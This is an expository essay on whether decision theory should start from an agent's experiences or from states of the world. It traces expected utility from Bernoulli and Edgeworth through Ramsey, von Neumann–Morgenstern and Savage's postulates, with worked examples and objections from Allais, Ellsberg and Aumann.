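# Whether Decision Theory Should Start from an Agent's Experiences or from States of the World

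## The question, and how utility was understood before 1954

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a shopper or a legislature, should choose when it does not know what its choice will bring about. Most work in the field rests on the rule that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how good the agent considers an outcome, and expected utility is an average over the ways things might turn out. Philosophers and economists mostly agree on how to calculate expected utility, but they disagree about what a theory must take as given first. Theories with a world-first foundation begin with a set of possible states of the world and define belief and utility over them. Theories with an agent-first foundation begin with what the agent observes, does, remembers or can think about, and treat the world as something the agent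 infers.

### An umbrella, with numbers

A woman leaving for work wonders whether to take her umbrella. Her options, taking it and leaving it, are called acts. How her day goes also depends on the weather, which she does not control. A state of the world describes everything relevant to the decision that is outside her control, and this decision needs only two states, rain and no rain. An act and a state together determine an outcome, and each outcome has a utility.

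| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Dry, umbrella to carry: 7 | Dry, umbrella to carry: 7 |
| Leave the umbrella | Wet: 0 | Dry, hands free: 10 |

She also has a degree of belief in each state, its probability, which is a number between 0 and 1; across all the states these numbers add up to 1. The expected utility of an act A, with outcomes O₁ to Oₙ in states S₁ to Sₙ, is

EU(A) = P(S₁) × U(O₁) + P(S₂) × U(O₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ).

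If she gives rain a probability of 0.2, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. Taking it has a utility of 7 whether or not it rains, so she should leave it.

Then she looks out of the window and sees dark clouds. What she needs now is a conditional probability, the probability of rain given dark clouds:

P(rain | clouds) = P(rain and clouds) / P(clouds).

Suppose she expects dark clouds on 25 of every 100 mornings at this time of year, and rain on 15 of those 25. Then the probability of rain given dark clouds is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella drops to 4, and she should take it. The two acts have equal expected utility when the probability of rain is 0.3.

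Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, uses the same scheme for a traveller who can walk to an appointment and arrive a little late, or take a bus that will be early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. He gives walking a utility of −1 in either case, and the bus a utility of 1 in light traffic and −2 in heavy traffic. If the two are equally likely, the bus has an expected utility of −0.5, which makes it the better choice. Walking becomes better when the probability of heavy traffic exceeds two-thirds.

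The traveller is not given such a table, and Bradley notes that expected utility theory does not require anyone to draw one up. Several tables can fit the same situation. For Bradley, a good one picks out features that the person can judge and that would change the choice if their probability or utility changed. In the umbrella case, these are rain and getting wet, not dust storms on Mars or getting hungry. A "state of the world" can therefore be as simple as "rain" or, in some theories, a complete physical description of the universe.

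### Evidence, concern and measurement

A world-first foundation starts with the columns of the umbrella table, which are states of the world. Rain and dark clouds are both facts about the weather, and when the agent sees dark clouds, she rules out the states in which the sky is clear. An agent-first foundation starts with the look of the sky, her memories of similar mornings and the forecast she heard on the radio. Rain is then a hypothesis she uses to explain these experiences and predict what she will feel on her face. Either approach can arrive at 0.6. The dispute is over which description a theorist may take as given at the start.

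A separate question is what the agent may care about. The rainy outcome could be bad because she feels wet or because she is wet. This makes no difference with umbrellas, since being wet and feeling wet go together, but it matters when a friend's betrayal never comes to light. Someone who gives the same utility to a loyal friend and to a perfect deceiver cares only about her own experiences, and many people would refuse to do that. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory begins with states of the world, did not limit consequences to experiences. Bradley quotes him as saying that a consequence may be "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned".

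Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, contrasts two accounts of where utilities such as 7, 0 and 10 come from. On what he calls the naive reading, perhaps the dominant one from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, probabilities and utilities come before preference, and an agent ought to prefer the act with the higher expected utility. On the orthodox view, preferences among acts are basic, and if they satisfy certain axioms, one can prove that some probability function and some utility function reproduce them. Such a proof is called a representation theorem, and on the usual interpretation the two functions are mathematical constructs with no further reality. Easwaran points out that this is awkward, because if having certain utilities just is having preferences that match them, the expected utility formula no longer gives any advice. If a woman leaves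 her umbrella at home when the calculation favours taking it, she has not gone against her utilities, because 7, 0 and 10 were not her utilities in the first place.

These three issues are easy to confuse, usually because people infer from the claim that a person's only evidence is her own experience, which is at least plausible, that experience is all she can want, which does not follow. Suppose an elderly woman is deciding whether to leave her savings to a village school or to a nephew. Her evidence is letters from the head teacher, a set of accounts and her memories of visiting. From these she infers a probability of 0.7 that the school will still be open in ten years. She assigns a utility of 10 to the money keeping an open school going, 0 to it being lost with a closed school, and 6 to her nephew having it, which she takes to be certain. Leaving the money to the school therefore has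 an expected utility of 7, compared with 6 for leaving it to her nephew. She used her own evidence to estimate the probabilities, but she will experience none of the outcomes she valued, because she will have died before they occur.

The reverse combination is just as coherent. A theorist could start with complete physical descriptions of the universe and set the utility of each by the amount of pleasure in one woman's nervous system. That would be a world-first theory of an agent who cares only about her own experiences. Each of these theories leaves open whether the 10 and the 6 measure something in her or summarize how she chooses.

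The answers constrain each other at one point. Some theories attach utility only to observation histories, the sequences of an agent's actions and the observations that followed them. Two lives that look the same to the agent then get the same utility, so the secret betrayal does not lower it. This problem comes from the decision about which things have utility. A theory can start from observations without making that decision, as the example of the woman with the will shows.

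### Utility as a feeling

Bradley traces the rule of maximizing expected utility to eighteenth-century debates over the value of gambles, and credits Daniel Bernoulli with the earliest precise statement of something like it. The problematic gamble was the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and collects 2 ducats if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and then pays 2ⁿ ducats, so each possible length of game adds one ducat to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. Yet nobody would give everything they own to play. Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of a person's wealth instead of the wealth itself. For a player who owns nothing else, the average is ½ log 2 + ¼ log 4 + ⅛ log 8 + …, which equals log 4, so that player should value the game at 4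 ducats.

That is a sensible figure, but it leaves open what the logarithm measures. Jeremy Bentham gave the answer that English economists later took up. His *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789, defines utility as the property of an object by which it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good or happiness, or to prevent their opposites, for the party whose interest is in question. Bentham treated those five terms as equivalent, and their opposites likewise. In this sense, utility is a property of the umbrella, which has it because of what somebody will feel. In his fourth chapter, on how to measure a "lot" of pleasure or pain, he wrote that its value to a single person depends partly on its intensity, duration, nearness in time and certainty. Probability was therefore already in the calculation, though Bentham gave no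 formula for it.

In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), William Stanley Jevons sought formulas for wealth and value. He explained both by indefinitely small amounts of pleasure and pain, and compared the laws of exchange to the equilibrium of a lever. Francis Edgeworth, an Irish economist of the next generation, went further in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) and asked what the unit of pleasure could be. According to *Edgeworth’s exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he meant to make utilitarianism an exact science using evolutionary biology and psychophysics, Gustav Fechner's new study of how the strength of a sensation varies with the strength of its stimulus.

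Edgeworth's unit was the just perceivable increment, the smallest addition to a pleasure that a person can notice. He argued that all such increments are equal. Suppose that someone preferred one of them to another. Since Edgeworth set aside any motive other than pleasure, she must prefer it because it is more pleasurable. But then she can notice the difference, so the larger increment must contain at least two noticeable steps, which contradicts its definition as a single step. He acknowledged that this was not a deduction and compared it to the rule in probability that cases count as equal when we are equally undecided between them, which people agree to act on without being able to say quite why.

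With a unit in hand he could imagine the instrument, a "hedonimeter" that traces the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment on a moving plate. If h(t) is the height at time t, her happiness between times t₀ and t₁ is the area under the curve:

H = ∫ h(t) dt, from t₀ to t₁.

Edgeworth noted that, even in the ideal case, thought and feeling may run faster at some times than at others. A state with three increments of intensity and a double rate of flow should perhaps count as six, and a state with two increments and a single rate as two. To get from one person's happiness to everyone's, he assumed that a just perceivable increment has the same value whoever feels it, and then added up over all sentient beings.

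Edgeworth's theory firmly settles two of the three issues above. Utility is basic, since it exists before anyone chooses anything, and only experience has it. The woman's legacy to the school adds nothing to her own curve, which stops when she dies; it can only raise the pupils' curves. But the theory describes her from the outside, as a physicist would describe a gas, using what someone else's instrument records on a plate rather than starting from her own evidence. The instrument is the weak point. Edgeworth admitted that his equation was true only "in the limit of perfect evolution", and no later economist had a hedonimeter to test it with.

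### Rankings without quantities

Economists found that they could do without a measure of pleasure. To explain what a shopper buys at given prices, they need only know which of any two baskets of goods she prefers, or whether she is indifferent between them. Joining up the baskets she likes equally well gives an indifference curve, and economists could use a map of such curves in place of quantities of pleasure. This approach is called ordinalism, and Vilfredo Pareto was its chief early advocate. Quiggin (2002) writes in *Expected utility* that economists of the 1930s and 1940s rewrote their subject in terms of preferences and so got rid of utility, seemingly for good, along with the link to utilitarianism.

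An ordinalist may assign numbers to options, but only the order of the numbers matters. If a man prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, then 3, 2 and 1 describe his preferences correctly, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Any transformation that keeps the numbers in the same order describes the same preferences.

A ranking is enough to explain shopping, but not the decision about the umbrella, because the expected-utility formula takes averages, and averages depend on the gaps between numbers. Suppose the man prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and is offered either a coffee or a cup that a coin toss will fill with tea or milk. If tea, coffee and milk are numbered 3, 2 and 1, the toss is worth 2, the same as the coffee, and he should be indifferent. If they are numbered 100, 2 and 1, the toss is worth 50.5, and he should choose it. If they are numbered 3, 2.9 and 1, he should take the coffee.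 All three sets of numbers imply the same choices between drinks but different choices about the gamble. Anyone who wants to keep the formula therefore has to find some further fact about the man that fixes the gaps, and after ordinalism that fact should not be about the intensity of his feelings. Pareto noticed that judgments of the form "tea is further above coffee than coffee is above milk" would suffice, but it is hard to say what behavior would show such a judgment to be true.

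### Ramsey's derivation of belief and value, 1926

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, had already derived expected utility from preferences in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Bradley calls this the first axiomatic derivation and thinks it in many ways better than what came later. It yields a person's degrees of belief as well as her values. A single choice isn't enough to separate the two, because it reflects both. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home may think rain unlikely, or she may not mind getting wet.

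Ramsey got round this with what *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls conditional prospects, of the form "A if N is true, B if it is not". He first looked for a proposition N that is ethically neutral, meaning that the agent does not care, for its own sake or in combination with anything else, whether it is true. How a coin lands will usually do. Suppose the agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between "A if N, B if not" and "B if N, A if not". If she thought either N or its negation more likely, she would prefer the prospect that gives her A in the likelier case, so she must believe N to degree ½. N has to be neutral because if N were sunshine and A a picnic, a liking for sunny picnics would look like a belief that the sun will shine.

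A proposition with probability ½ is a measuring rod for value. Let v(A) be the value of A, and suppose that she is indifferent between "A if N, D if not" and "B if N, C if not". Then

½v(A) + ½v(D) = ½v(B) + ½v(C), and hence v(A) − v(B) = v(C) − v(D).

Her choices reveal that the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D, which is the kind of fact Pareto needed. Enough comparisons of this sort give a numerical scale for everything she ranks.

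We can now calculate her other degrees of belief. Suppose that on her scale a day at the seaside has value 10, an afternoon at the cinema 7 and a day at home 0, and that she is indifferent between the cinema for certain and "seaside if the trains are running, home if not". If p is her degree of belief that the trains are running, then 7 = p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0, so p = 0.7.

The method's weakness is its assumptions. Philosophers have often questioned ethical neutrality, because a person might care at least a little about everything. She must also be able to rank any prize on any condition, however odd the combination. And Ramsey began from the doubtful psychological hypothesis that people act to maximize expected value. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he dropped the psychological reading and treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency. On that reading, a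 person whose degrees of belief break the laws has inconsistent attitudes but does not refute the theory. Ramsey died the next year, and economists took little notice of the essay for a long time.

### The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern brought numerical utility back in 1944. Quiggin remarks that economists had only just eliminated it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed it for their theory of games, in which players often do best to choose at random. Their problem was easier than Ramsey's because they took probabilities as given, and understood them as frequencies in long runs of trials. In their account, a person ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a stated chance for each.

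The axioms require her ranking to be complete, meaning that of any two lotteries she prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Continuity requires that if she ranks A above B and B above C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse. However good or bad a prize is, a small enough chance of it will not reverse her ranking. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery that gives A with some chance and C otherwise to one that gives B with the same chance and C otherwise, whatever C is. (The 1944 list leaves independence implicit, because its letters stand for classes of equally good prospects, and one member of a class can always replace another.) Finally, only the overall chances count, so a 0.5 chance of a 0.4 chance of a prize is the same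 as a 0.2 chance of it.

The theorem is that if her preferences satisfy these axioms, one can attach a number to every outcome in such a way that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. An example shows how to find it. Give "nothing" the value 0 and a banana the value 1, and offer her an apple for certain against some chance of a banana and otherwise nothing. When the chance is 0.5 she takes the apple, and when it is 0.7 she takes the gamble. Continuity guarantees a point in between at which she is indifferent. If that point is 0.6, then

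U(apple) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

We can also use the number to work out what she should prefer in choices she has not yet faced. A one-half chance of an apple has a utility of 0.3 for her and a one-quarter chance of a banana has a utility of 0.25, so she should prefer the chance of an apple. If she does not, her preferences break one of the axioms.

The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If nothing is instead assigned 20 and a banana 70, the same indifference puts the apple at 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. One may replace U by aU + b, for any positive a and any b, without changing any preference. Since the chances in a lottery add up to 1, the expected value of every lottery changes from EU to a × EU + b, which preserves their order. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. A change of scale also preserves the ratio of two differences in utility. The apple lies 60 per cent of the way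 from nothing to a banana on the first scale, and (50 − 20) / (70 − 20) is also 0.6. But it makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another, since a different zero would change the ratio. Nor can one compare the apple's 0.6 with another person's 0.6, because each scale has its own arbitrary unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern said explicitly that they were dealing with one person at a time. Edgeworth's sum over all sentient beings needs a common unit, which the theorem does not supply.

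They expected ordinalists to see this as a step backwards, and replied with the history of heat. At first, people could defend only a ranking of bodies from colder to warmer. Thermometers later fixed the temperature scale except for its zero and its unit. They argued that the ability to rank lotteries does the same for utility. They added that indifference curves already presuppose a complete ranking, so an ordinalist who denies completeness has to give up the curves, while one who accepts it and lets people rank lotteries as well as goods has to accept numerical utility. The reply is effective, but it depends entirely on the extension to lotteries, where independence is a much stronger demand than anything needed to explain how people choose among goods.

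It is less clear what the number measures. According to the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, an online guide to the history of economics, the 1944 hypothesis is formally identical to Bernoulli's but has a somewhat different interpretation. Bernoulli began with the worth of money to its owner and averaged it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with choices among lotteries, and admitted that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which averaging is legitimate. They asked whether this begged the question, since a person might enjoy or dislike taking a chance in itself, and answered that such a "utility of gambling" cannot be stated without contradiction in their system. So the apple's 0.6 need not mean that it gives 60 per cent of the pleasure of a banana. A woman who enjoys the apple only half as much as the banana might still settle on 0.6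 because she hates uncertainty.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's outcomes can be anything a person can rank, including what happens to a school after her death. Their lotteries contain only prizes and chances, with no states of the world or observations. That is enough for a roulette wheel, but the woman at her front door has to get her probability of rain from somewhere else. They remarked that one could axiomatize probability and preference together, but left this for another occasion. Ramsey had sketched how to do it eighteen years earlier. Bradley credits Savage's 1954 book with the first derivation of both from conditions that are plainly candidates for requirements of rationality.

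## Savage's theory of 1954 begins with states of the world

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, set out to derive both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences alone. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces his theory to two lines of work. In one, Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probabilities by the odds at which she will bet. The other is the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which takes probabilities as given and yields utilities. Savage combined the two in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). According to Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), economists and Bayesian statisticians widely accept his theorem as the normative foundation of decision under uncertainty, though most have used it without examining how it works.

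### An omelette with six eggs

Savage's own illustration is a man who is finishing an omelette. His wife has already broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg lies on the table, either good or rotten. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (2015), by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu, sets the example out like this:

| | Good | Rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
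| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage calls the outcomes in the table's cells "consequences". He defines an act as a function f that assigns an outcome f(s) to every state s, so each act is a row of the table. Two ways of getting rid of an egg are therefore the same act if they have the same outcome in every state.

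This definition allows 6 × 6 = 36 acts, because the table contains six different outcomes and an act can assign any of them to each of the two states. Savage's theorem assumes that the man has preferences among all 36, although he can perform only three. In general, if S is the set of states and X is the set of outcomes, the person must rank every function from S to X.

### From preferences to probabilities and utilities

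Savage laid down seven postulates, P1 to P7. P1 is that the person's preferences among acts are complete and transitive, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. P2, the sure-thing principle, is about events, which are sets of states, such as those in which it rains. If two acts differ only when some event E happens, her preference between them should depend only on what they yield if E happens. It should therefore stay the same if the results they share outside E are replaced with any other shared results.

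The French economist Maurice Allais thought that many people would break this rule. In Bradley's version of his example, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets from a hat, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–10 | Tickets 11–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| g | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| f′ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| g′ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

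The acts f and g differ only on tickets 1 to 10, where f′ matches f and g′ matches g. Anyone who prefers f to g should therefore prefer f′ to g′. Allais guessed that many people would choose f and g′, and experiments have repeatedly confirmed this. Many subjects stick to their choices even after someone points out the conflict.

Defenders of the principle reply that the table omits regret. A person who chooses g and draws ticket 1 will regret giving up a certain million, whereas a person who chooses g′ and draws ticket 1 would probably have won nothing anyway. If "nothing, with bitter regret" is a different outcome from "nothing", the two pairs no longer match and the principle does not apply. Bradley thinks this helps defend P2 as a requirement of rationality, but acknowledges that an observer can then no longer tell what situation a person faces without knowing how she would feel about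 it.

Savage next infers a person's beliefs from her preferences between bets. Each bet gives her the better of two outcomes if a particular event happens and the worse one if it doesn't. If she prefers the bet on E to the bet on F, Savage counts her as thinking E more probable. P3 requires her ranking of outcomes to be the same given any event that she does not dismiss as practically impossible. P4 requires her choice of event to be the same whatever the prize. P5 requires her to prefer at least one outcome to another, since otherwise there would be no prize.

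This test does not always produce a sensible ordering. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". By Savage's test, they think red more probable than black, and "black or yellow" more probable than "red or yellow". No probability function allows both, because adding yellow to each side can't change which is more probable. Most of Savage's supporters call these people irrational. Others conclude that it can be rational to have no exact probability for black.

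P6 makes it possible to derive numerical probabilities from a consistent ordering. It requires that, if the person prefers f to g, one can divide the states into finitely many events, each so small that changing the outcome of f or g on any one of them does not change her preference. Two states are too few for this, but one can split them by adding the results of coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the woman with the umbrella is equally willing to bet on any of them. If she would rather bet on rain than on a set of 614 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 615 than on rain, then her probability of rain is between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, which is 0.60 to two decimal places. More tosses can narrow this range as far as one likes. Savage's proof does not need a fair coin, only that for every n one can divide the states into n events such that any r + 1 of them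 together are at least as probable as any r of them.

Once events have probabilities, an act with finitely many outcomes can be treated as a lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives the utilities of the outcomes. If no omelette has utility 0 and a six-egg omelette has utility 10, then a five-egg omelette has utility 7 when the man is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a 0.7 chance of the six-egg omelette with a 0.3 chance of none. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

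Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy the postulates, there are a probability function P and a utility function U such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. P is unique, and U is unique except for its zero and unit.

Suppose that washing a saucer and wasting a good egg each lower the value of an outcome by 1 unit. If p is the man's probability that the egg is good, the expected value is 10p for breaking it into the bowl, 6 + 3p for breaking it into the saucer, and 7 − p for throwing it away. He should throw the egg away if p is below 0.25, break it into the bowl if p is above about 0.86, and use the saucer if p is in between.

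Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, remark that a man at a stove would also reason from probabilities and utilities to preferences. He would think about how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much he minds washing up, and only then prefer one act to another. Savage's theorem starts from preferences and derives probabilities and utilities because, if we can justify the postulates directly as requirements of rationality, we have also justified using probability and utility.

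### Small worlds

Savage defined a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", so a state can omit physical details that don't matter to the decision. "The egg is rotten", for example, is compatible with many arrangements of the molecules in the egg and in the rest of the universe. His consequences are even less like physical descriptions, and he suggested that one might call them "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". For example, the table includes a saucer to wash because the man will have to wash it.

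Savage called a problem with such coarse descriptions a small world. In his grand world, a consequence settles everything that matters to the person, and the states are detailed enough to determine which consequence each act will have. What a grand-world description must include depends on what she cares about, so even this is not a complete physical description. As Bradley reads him, Savage designed his theory for the grand world but thought it could work for a small one if the coarse description resembled the fine one closely enough.

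The decision maker has to define the small world, and Bradley argues that Savage's conditions make this very difficult. The act and the state must together determine the outcome, the state must be independent of the act, and the value of an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs. A woman deciding whether to buy health insurance could take good and poor health as her states and amounts of money as her outcomes. But when she is ill, she might need money more, to pay for help around the house, or enjoy it less. To fix this, she has to describe the outcomes in more detail, including how much her family would help and what care the government provides. The more detail she adds, the less likely it is that her act and a state as simple as "poor health" will determine the outcome.

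The states also cause trouble, because buying insurance can change their probabilities. Someone with insurance may take less care of her health, which insurers call moral hazard. To make the states independent of her choice, the woman would have to replace "good health" and "poor health" with the genetic, environmental and other factors that determine how insurance would affect her. Savage can rightly answer that these difficulties lie in applying the theory and disappear in the grand world. But nobody can write down the grand world, so in practice a person has to judge for herself whether her small world is good enough.

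If states must be independent of what the woman does, no state can specify whether she buys the insurance, however the states are redrawn. Her preferences among Savage's acts therefore don't reveal the probability that she will buy it, or of any event that her purchase would influence. Bradley objects that people plainly have beliefs about their own actions, so Savage cannot have shown that all degrees of belief can be measured from preferences, or that they must all obey the laws of probability.

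One could reply that a woman who is still making up her mind has no use for a forecast of her own decision. This seems right for the decision in front of her. It does not help with moral hazard, where she needs to know how likely she is to fall ill if she buys the insurance, and it does nothing for a theory that was meant to cover belief in general. (Richard Jeffrey's theory, which replaces states with propositions, does give probabilities to acts.)

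### The husband and the operation

In January 1971 the mathematician Robert Aumann wrote to Savage to question whether outcomes have the same value in every state. Jacques Drèze, an economist who worked on the same problem, published the letter in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Baccelli (2015) develops the case Aumann sketched in the letter in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*

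Mrs. Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants to find out what he really thinks of her chances. A decision theorist therefore offers him bets on the result. But Mr. Smith's life will be very different if his wife dies, and money may not have the same value to him then. Baccelli considers several ways he might react, all of which assume that x dollars have a utility of x for him if she lives.

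Suppose first that he thinks the operation equally likely to succeed or fail, and that widowhood would make him more cautious, so that x dollars would have a utility of √x if she dies and x if she lives. He may bet either on failure, which has a probability of 0.5, or on an event of probability 0.1 that can occur only if she lives, such as the operation succeeding and a certain lottery number coming up. If the prize is $100, the bet on failure has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the other bet 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the less probable event. If the prize is $9, the expected utilities are 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he bets on failure. His preferences violate P4, because the event he appears to think more probable changes with the prize. Yet his beliefs have stayed the same, and it is not irrational to become more cautious after a bereavement.

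He might instead turn to prayer and regard money as a burden, so that x dollars would have a utility of −x if she died. This breaks P3. He would rather hold a bet on something impossible, which never pays, than a bet on the operation failing, so by Savage's test he considers the impossible event more probable than his wife's death.

Savage replied that such cases describe the outcomes badly. Mr. Smith receives either $50 with his wife alive or $50 with his wife dead, and these are different outcomes with different utilities. Under this description, he no longer violates P3 or P4. This is the same move as adding regret to Allais's table, and it is plausible. But it causes trouble because Savage requires a person to rank every function from states to outcomes. One of these functions now assigns "$50 with his wife alive" to every state, including those in which she has died.

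### Acts that nobody could perform

An act that has the same outcome in every state is a constant act. Savage's method for finding the utility of a five-egg omelette used a constant act, since it asked the man to compare gambles with getting a five-egg omelette for certain. Gaifman and Liu note that Savage's proof needs every outcome to have a constant act, though he never states this assumption. The constant act for a good six-egg omelette would have to produce one even when the sixth egg is rotten. In another of Savage's examples, a woman must choose between buying a bathing suit and buying a tennis racket. The constant act for enjoying a swim with her friends would require her to enjoy it even while sitting on the beach with the racket and no suit. The man can perhaps imagine making a good omelette with a rotten egg, but Gaifman and Liu point out that he also has to take the possibility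 seriously enough to rank it alongside breaking an egg into a saucer.

The constant acts belong to a larger set, because the theory assumes that any way of assigning outcomes to states is an act the person can rank. Bradley, following the philosopher John Broome, calls this the rectangular field assumption. Many of these acts cause no difficulty. A man who cannot see inside an egg cannot choose "Break the egg into the bowl if it is good and throw it away if it is rotten", but he knows exactly what that would be like and would prefer it to anything in the table. Other acts are self-contradictory. Aumann objected to these too, and Savage answered that they "serve something like construction lines in geometry", since he thought a person could say whether an act would be attractive without being able to perform it.

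The comparison with a construction line works for the man who cannot see inside the egg. It is much less convincing for Bradley's example of a life insurance policy. Being paid while alive and being paid while dead are not equally good, so Savage has to treat "paid and dead" as a separate outcome. The person must then say how much she would like to be paid and dead in a state in which she is alive. That combination is impossible, whereas a construction line can be drawn. Even if she could answer, it is hard to see why rationality would require her to rank "paid and alive" against "paid and dead" in the same way whether she is alive or dead.

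Savage also told Aumann that "a consequence is in the last analysis an experience". The idea seems to be that once we know what someone experiences, the facts that caused it no longer affect its value. This is surprising, because in 1954 he had allowed a consequence to be anything a person could be concerned about, which would include a village school staying open after her death. In 1971 he reduced consequences to what the person feels, to keep their values the same in every state of the world. But the value of a feeling can still depend on the state. Bradley says that he generally prefers being amused to being sad, but not if a close friend has died.

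Savage therefore faces a dilemma about how finely to describe outcomes. If "$50" is an outcome, its value to Mr. Smith may vary with the state, and his preferences may violate P3 or P4. If the outcome is "$50 with his wife alive", its value is stable, but Mr. Smith must rank impossible acts, such as one that yields this outcome even in states where his wife is dead.

### Two constant acts instead of one for every outcome

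Gaifman and Liu show that most of the impossible acts are unnecessary. They assume only two constant acts, one better than the other, such as winning a small prize and winning nothing. The prize must be worth the same to the person in every state. Bets with these two outcomes are enough to derive probabilities as Savage did. Gaifman and Liu then find the utility of any other outcome by comparing it with the prize only in states where that outcome could occur.

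Their example is a man who plans to travel to a nearby city by plane and arrives at the airport to find the flight cancelled. "Arriving by plane" is impossible in the state in which there is no flight, and Savage's constant act would require it there. Suppose that the probability of the flight leaving is 0.8, and give the prize utility 1 and nothing utility 0. The man considers an act that brings him to the city by plane if the flight leaves and gives him nothing otherwise. He then looks for an event B, within the states in which the flight leaves, such that he would be equally happy to receive the prize if B happens and nothing otherwise. If the probability of B is 0.6, the first act has an expected utility of 0.6, and so

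0.8 × U(arriving by plane) = 0.6, which gives U(arriving by plane) = 0.75.

If arriving by plane is better than the prize, one reverses the comparison and looks for a part of the 0.8 on which arriving by plane is exactly as good as getting the prize for certain. The man never has to imagine flying on a cancelled plane.

They still need acts that nobody can perform, because they let a theorist combine one act's outcomes in some states with another act's outcomes in the rest. In the omelette problem, this gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of the original acts, plus the two constant acts, whereas Savage needs 36 acts. All nine combinations are coherent, because each outcome is assigned only to a state in which it could occur.

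Gaifman and Liu also drop a technical assumption that Savage disliked, that for every infinite sequence of events there is also an event that at least one of them happens. Replacing the constant acts limits their result to acts with finitely many possible outcomes, but they argue that real decisions never require acts with more. Savage noted that rounding the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond leaves a finite number of possibilities, though he did not think this a good reason to give up infinite sets.

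This answers most of the complaint about impossible acts, but it does not solve the problem with Mr. Smith's bets. Each of the two constant outcomes must have the same utility in every state, and no two sums of money meet this condition if he cares less about money when his wife is dead. The theorist also cannot tell from his preferences whether the condition is met.

### The same preferences with different probabilities

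Suppose there are two states, each with a probability of 0.5. An act that yields a utility of 8 in the first state and 2 in the second has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. Now change the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, multiply every utility in the first state by 0.625, and multiply every utility in the second by 2.5. The act now yields 5 in both states, so its expected utility is still 5. Since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, every other act also keeps its expected utility, and no preference changes. The original probabilities P can be replaced in this way by any probabilities P′ that give no state a probability of 0, if the utilities in each state s are multiplied by P(s)/P′(s).

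Savage's theorem yields a unique probability function only because he considers only utility functions that give an outcome the same number in every state. His postulates guarantee that such a function exists but not, as Baccelli puts it, that it is legitimate to use it. P3 requires only that outcomes keep the same ranking from state to state, and P4 allows them all to matter more in one state than in another.

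This can mislead Mrs. Smith. Suppose her husband thinks the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, and that he would enjoy everything half as much if she died, so that x dollars would have a utility of x if she lived and x/2 if she died. A bet that pays x dollars if the operation succeeds is worth 0.5x to him, and one that pays x dollars if it fails is worth 0.25x. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, but Savage's method puts his probability of success at two-thirds, although he believes it is one-half. If instead her death would leave him so devastated that money would not matter to him, he would be indifferent to any bet on failure, and the method would put his probability of failure at 0. Mrs. Smith might then agree to the operation because she thinks he is more confident of success than he is.

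The choice of small world can have the same effect. In an example adapted from Bradley, a woman considers high and low inflation equally likely, and £100 has a utility of 10 for her if inflation is low and 4 if it is high. If all the bets are in pounds, a bet on low inflation is worth 5 and a bet on high inflation 2, so Savage's method gives low inflation a probability of 5/7. If the prize is a case of wine, worth 7 to her either way, the method gives ½. Offering her both prizes reveals the problem, because she prefers the money when inflation is low and the wine when it is high, which violates P3. But if high inflation reduced the value of everything in the same proportion, offering her other prizes would not reveal the problem.

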